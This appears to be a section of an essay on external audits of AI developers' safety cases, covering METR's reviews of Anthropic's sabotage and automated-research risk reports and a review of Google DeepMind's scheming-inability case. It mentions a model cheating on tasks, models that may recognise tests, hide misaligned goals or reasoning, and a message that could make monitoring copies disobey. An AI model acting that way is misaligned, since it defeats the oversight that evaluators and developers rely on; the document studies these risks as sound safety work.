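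More access doesn't remove the problem entirely. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone could switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and either would be hard to rule out afterwards.

### Evidence the reviewer can't see or can't publish

An auditor can often read confidential evidence on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board should get the full audit report and the public should get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The auditor should also judge whether the top claim follows from the public version alone. If it doesn't, readers need to know that they are relying on her word for the rest.

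The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case worked mainly from published documents, so they couldn't tell whether the company had kept a detailed hazard analysis private or had never done one. They recommend that a developer at least disclose that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

A reviewer can sometimes learn a little about records she isn't allowed to read. When Zhu and Chang withheld the private contents of their 30 records, the program could still confirm that none was missing and that both arms of the experiment had followed the same rules, but it could no longer confirm any of the financial results.

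The conclusion the auditor can honestly draw depends on the withheld item's role. If the developer withholds E3, she can write only that the top claim holds provided the tested model is the released one, which she hasn't confirmed. If it withholds the expert-run trial (E2), she can't ignore the omission, even though E1 supports the same claim, because the experts may have found that the model has the skill. She can write that E1, E3 and E4 support the top claim, provided nothing in E2 contradicts it.

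If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. They also think an independent process should settle disputes. If the top claim depends on the withheld evidence, as it does with E3, the auditor would then report that the developer has not supported that claim.

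## What reviews of AI developers' cases found

Two groups have published detailed reviews of AI developers' safety arguments. METR has reviewed a series of reports by Anthropic, and a team of six reviewed Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but each uses evidence to argue for a conclusion about how safe the company's models are, so a reviewer can ask what that conclusion depends on.

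### Asking the developer which evidence is critical

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

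METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if the evidence were wrong or had come out differently. Anthropic relied on three general claims: that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It gave several kinds of evidence for each claim without ranking them. METR classed this as a minor issue. Its staff spent about two months on the review, from August 20 to late October. They read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from the tests, and they could put questions to Anthropic's researchers. The same issue would be a major one for an auditor with a week to decide which files to open.

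METR also gave Anthropic its own "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. These included the assumptions that Anthropic hadn't trained the model to conceal a relevant ability and that METR had good enough access to the model to draw out its best performance. METR asked Anthropic to show the answers to Anthropic employees, and planned to interview some who hadn't yet seen them. It completed only one interview, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

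One entry on the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training had penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour, it might have learned to leave such thoughts out, and innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence that its aims were innocent. Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR couldn't check everything this way, and had to accept Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

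METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It thought Opus 4 might recognise tests without writing that it had, which would weaken the tests for dangerous goals. But it found this less worrying given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's very limited abilities. That reassurance won't last, since Anthropic is trying to make each model more capable than the last.

### The developer's list and one addition

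Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which it shared with METR in February 2026, included a list of load-bearing claims. The list set out what must remain true for the assessment to cover other models in the near future, which would help Anthropic decide when to write a new report. This was a narrower purpose than METR had asked for. An auditor would also want to know which test results the conclusion about Opus 4.6 depended on.

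In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with the list only because it left out the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that could give the model more opportunity for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. Sabotage inside another AI company was one of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. Anthropic's evidence about its own monitoring is of little use in assessing a rival with weaker safeguards, so the argument about that route would be much weaker if a rival came to depend on Claude.

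No test of the model could establish this claim. A reviewer would have to look at sales or usage records, and the claim could become false without any change to the model or to Anthropic's safeguards. The 2025 report had included this claim, so comparing a new list with the previous one is an easy way to find omissions.

### Doubts about the tests for misalignment

METR had about three weeks for this review, from February 11 to March 4. It saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

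METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's tests could detect a misaligned model. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals in these tests. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often it did so and how this changed its behaviour. METR also listed bad behaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although it hadn't looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. None of this behaviour amounted to a dangerous plan, but if the tests missed misbehaviour that METR happened to know about, they could also have missed something worse.

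Several of METR's other points concern shared sources of error. Anthropic relied largely on Opus 4.5 to grade some tests of whether Opus 4.6 would overlook another copy's bad behaviour. METR recommended using several different language models for important checks, along with human review, so that one model's blind spot would do less damage. It also warned that a message that gets one copy of Claude to disobey its instructions might work on the copies that monitor it.

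An error in one experiment affected METR's view of the rest of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems elsewhere in the report.

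METR gave a verdict on each part of Anthropic's argument. It was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals. It only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about three of the eight routes to catastrophe, because the argument for those three relied on the disputed tests. It agreed about the other five, and that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

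### A survey of 16 employees

METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do alone. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied on the same survey in another report that month to argue that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. A fault in the survey would therefore weaken both reports.

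In the second report, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, because it understands AI research best. Most of the automated tests could not rule out the ability because Opus 4.6 scored too well on them, so Anthropic surveyed its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. METR reviewed this argument between March 6 and April 27, using the survey questions and other unpublished material, and reported the results in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

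The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the result could not have ruled out a substantial risk, yet Anthropic was using the survey to support the words "very low". METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

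Five of the 16 originally gave a higher answer. Three thought the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, any corrections would mostly make the model look safer. METR read summaries of the conversations, not the conversations themselves, and saw no sign of strong pressure.

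Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers, but it later learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 answers of "below 50%" and one missing answer. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, and Anthropic was expected to correct it.

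Correcting the count did little to show whether the evidence was adequate. Even with 16 valid answers, the survey couldn't have distinguished a 1% risk from a 49% risk. A reviewer could have found this larger problem from the question alone, before asking for the answers.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the results. Employees could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, having run randomised trials on the subject with software developers.

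The argument would have had gaps even if the survey had been perfect. METR thought it likely that AI research would give early warning for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly. METR also said it lacked the expertise to check the claim for subjects such as biological weapons. It further objected that a model could be dangerous without completely automating research. Progress could still become much faster if AI systems ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

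### Why METR's verdict is a removal test

METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on outside evidence, namely its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

METR doesn't call this a removal test, but it judged the same conclusion with different amounts of evidence:

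| Evidence | METR's judgement of "very low risk" |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report alone | Would likely disagree |
| The report and Anthropic's private answers | Not enough without outside evidence |
| The report, the private answers and outside evidence | Agree |

The table shows that METR's agreement depends on the outside evidence, which Anthropic's written argument doesn't include. That argument depends instead on the survey, which METR considered too weak to support it.

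The test is incomplete. METR doesn't say whether it would still agree if it had the outside evidence but not the survey, so the survey may have been unnecessary. METR also doesn't separate its own evaluations from the record of public use, so a reader can't tell whether either would be enough alone. The people who imagined having only Anthropic's report already knew about the outside evidence, which may have affected their answer.

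The record of public use began only after the model was released, so it couldn't have justified the release. If a regulator had asked METR beforehand whether Anthropic had shown that the risk was very low, the answer would probably have been no. The next model will also have no record of public use when it is released.

Months without incidents are also better evidence for some claims than for others. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and assumes that a safe model would never cause a visible incident. If a dangerous model would have a 90% chance of causing one by now, the absence of incidents lowers her estimate to 1.1%, but if that chance were only 10%, her estimate would fall only to 9.1%. An AI that could do most of a scientist's job would be hard for the public to miss, since many users would try to make money from it, whereas a model hiding its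 aims might well cause no visible incidents for months. The same record of public use should therefore count for more in METR's review of automated research than in its review of sabotage.

### An attack on a premise

The review of Google DeepMind's case had much less help from the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

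The reviewers tested the premise that harm through scheming needs both exceptional stealth and situational awareness by looking for counterexamples and reading the evidence Google DeepMind had cited. Google DeepMind supported the premise partly by claiming that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and cited "threat modelling and examples" for this. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees, which they called an intuitive analogy. They judged that the papers cited for the claim about situational awareness showed at most that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

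This was an inexpensive check on a premise with no backup, because the reviewers needed only the published paper and its references.

Their counterexamples are less decisive, because only the faulty CrowdStrike update contradicts the premise under the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in its case, so the reviewers chose a definition that included losses above $1 billion. The CrowdStrike update caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone, but the trading error at Knight Capital cost a little over $460 million.

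The reviewers also thought that Google DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and that the tests of awareness were too narrow. They considered calculating likelihood ratios, but used five verbal ratings instead of reporting figures, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. More importantly, the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right abilities, and a more precise total wouldn't have settled that. The two people who assigned the ratings found that doing so made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the ratings themselves weren't directly useful.

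They then built their three countercases around parts of the argument that its conclusion depended on. In one, they challenged the use of the test results to show that the model lacked the abilities. In another, they challenged the comparison between overseeing an employee and overseeing an AI, which can act faster and produce more work than people can check. In the third, they argued that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes and runs it, as in aviation and medical devices.

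The reviewers concluded that the case had important gaps for such a high-stakes decision. They didn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm, and they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to approve the model or had written it purely as research. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than the one Google DeepMind intended it to meet.

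The reviewers had to write their own analysis of how harm might occur and how serious it would be, because they had none from Google DeepMind. They say closer contact with the company would have saved them work, since they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further.

### Better access and heavier redactions

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of these reports but hadn't done so (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). METR nevertheless reviewed two sections that autumn, with very different levels of access.

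*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version is enough to examine the reasoning, but not to compare a claim with the logs behind it.

To review the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report, METR interviewed employees and studied internal data over about 11 weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic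 acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

METR could also compare the public report with the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to two. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

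Readers of METR's work face a similar problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the longer study METR published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table at least shows readers where they are relying on METR's word, but they can't judge for themselves whether the conclusion would hold without a redacted item.

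Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable for technical details but weaker for a rounded figure that would help the public understand a safety claim. His full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

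### How the reviews compare

| Review | Evidence available | Time | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 sabotage report | Unredacted report, written answers, one formal employee interview | About two months | Checked for confidential information; changed nothing |
| METR, Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | About three weeks | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one minor issue |
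| METR, February section on automated research | Unpublished supplement, summaries of survey follow-ups | About seven weeks | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| *Lessons from External Review*, Google DeepMind | Mainly published documents | Three months, part-time | Could comment on a draft |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, August misalignment section | Internal version of the report | Not stated | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
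| METR, automated research at Anthropic | Private report, internal data, employee interviews | About 11 weeks | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence |

The reviews with the best and the least evidence are also the hardest to compare. Anyone can check the Google DeepMind review against the published case, but the reviewers couldn't see what the company had kept private. METR saw much more at Anthropic in the autumn, but its findings are much harder for the public to verify.

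A veto can influence a review even if the developer never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to get it published. METR disclosed Anthropic's veto each time and said it wanted to replace it with a right to redact only. Under the arrangement that began in October 2026, six METR employees can publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its reviews, KSL reports, but it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models.

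Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's draft reviews, which makes the problems harder to count. METR's 2025 review went from six significant issues to three before publication, and the updated review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Some revisions supplied better reasoning or information. Others, such as adding "modest" to the description of the improvements in the survey question, made the wording more accurate but left the evidence as weak as before. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use the earlier review, because it covers the report as METR first received it.

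Neither METR's three earlier reviews nor the steps listed in the Google DeepMind review include removing every item in turn. The Google DeepMind reviewers came closest, since two of them went through every element of the argument looking for reasons to doubt it. But a list of doubts doesn't show which of them would defeat the top claim. METR's severity ratings partly show this, because a "critical" issue is one serious enough to make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. METR rated no issue "critical" in the three reviews. The ratings apply to one issue at a time, so three "significant" issues that are harmless separately could still defeat the top claim together.

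A fuller test would have been manageable for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Anthropic used four general claims against all eight routes to catastrophe, so removing each claim alone and then each pair would have taken ten judgements. METR had already formed an opinion on every claim. The results might have shown whether the conclusion would still hold with both the disputed tests for misalignment and the limits on the model's abilities removed. METR also thought Anthropic had supported those limits poorly.

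Reviewers could publish results like these even when they can't publish the evidence. Without revealing anything about how Anthropic trains its models, METR could write that its conclusion depends on a certain redacted item, or that it would still hold if any one of five such items were removed.
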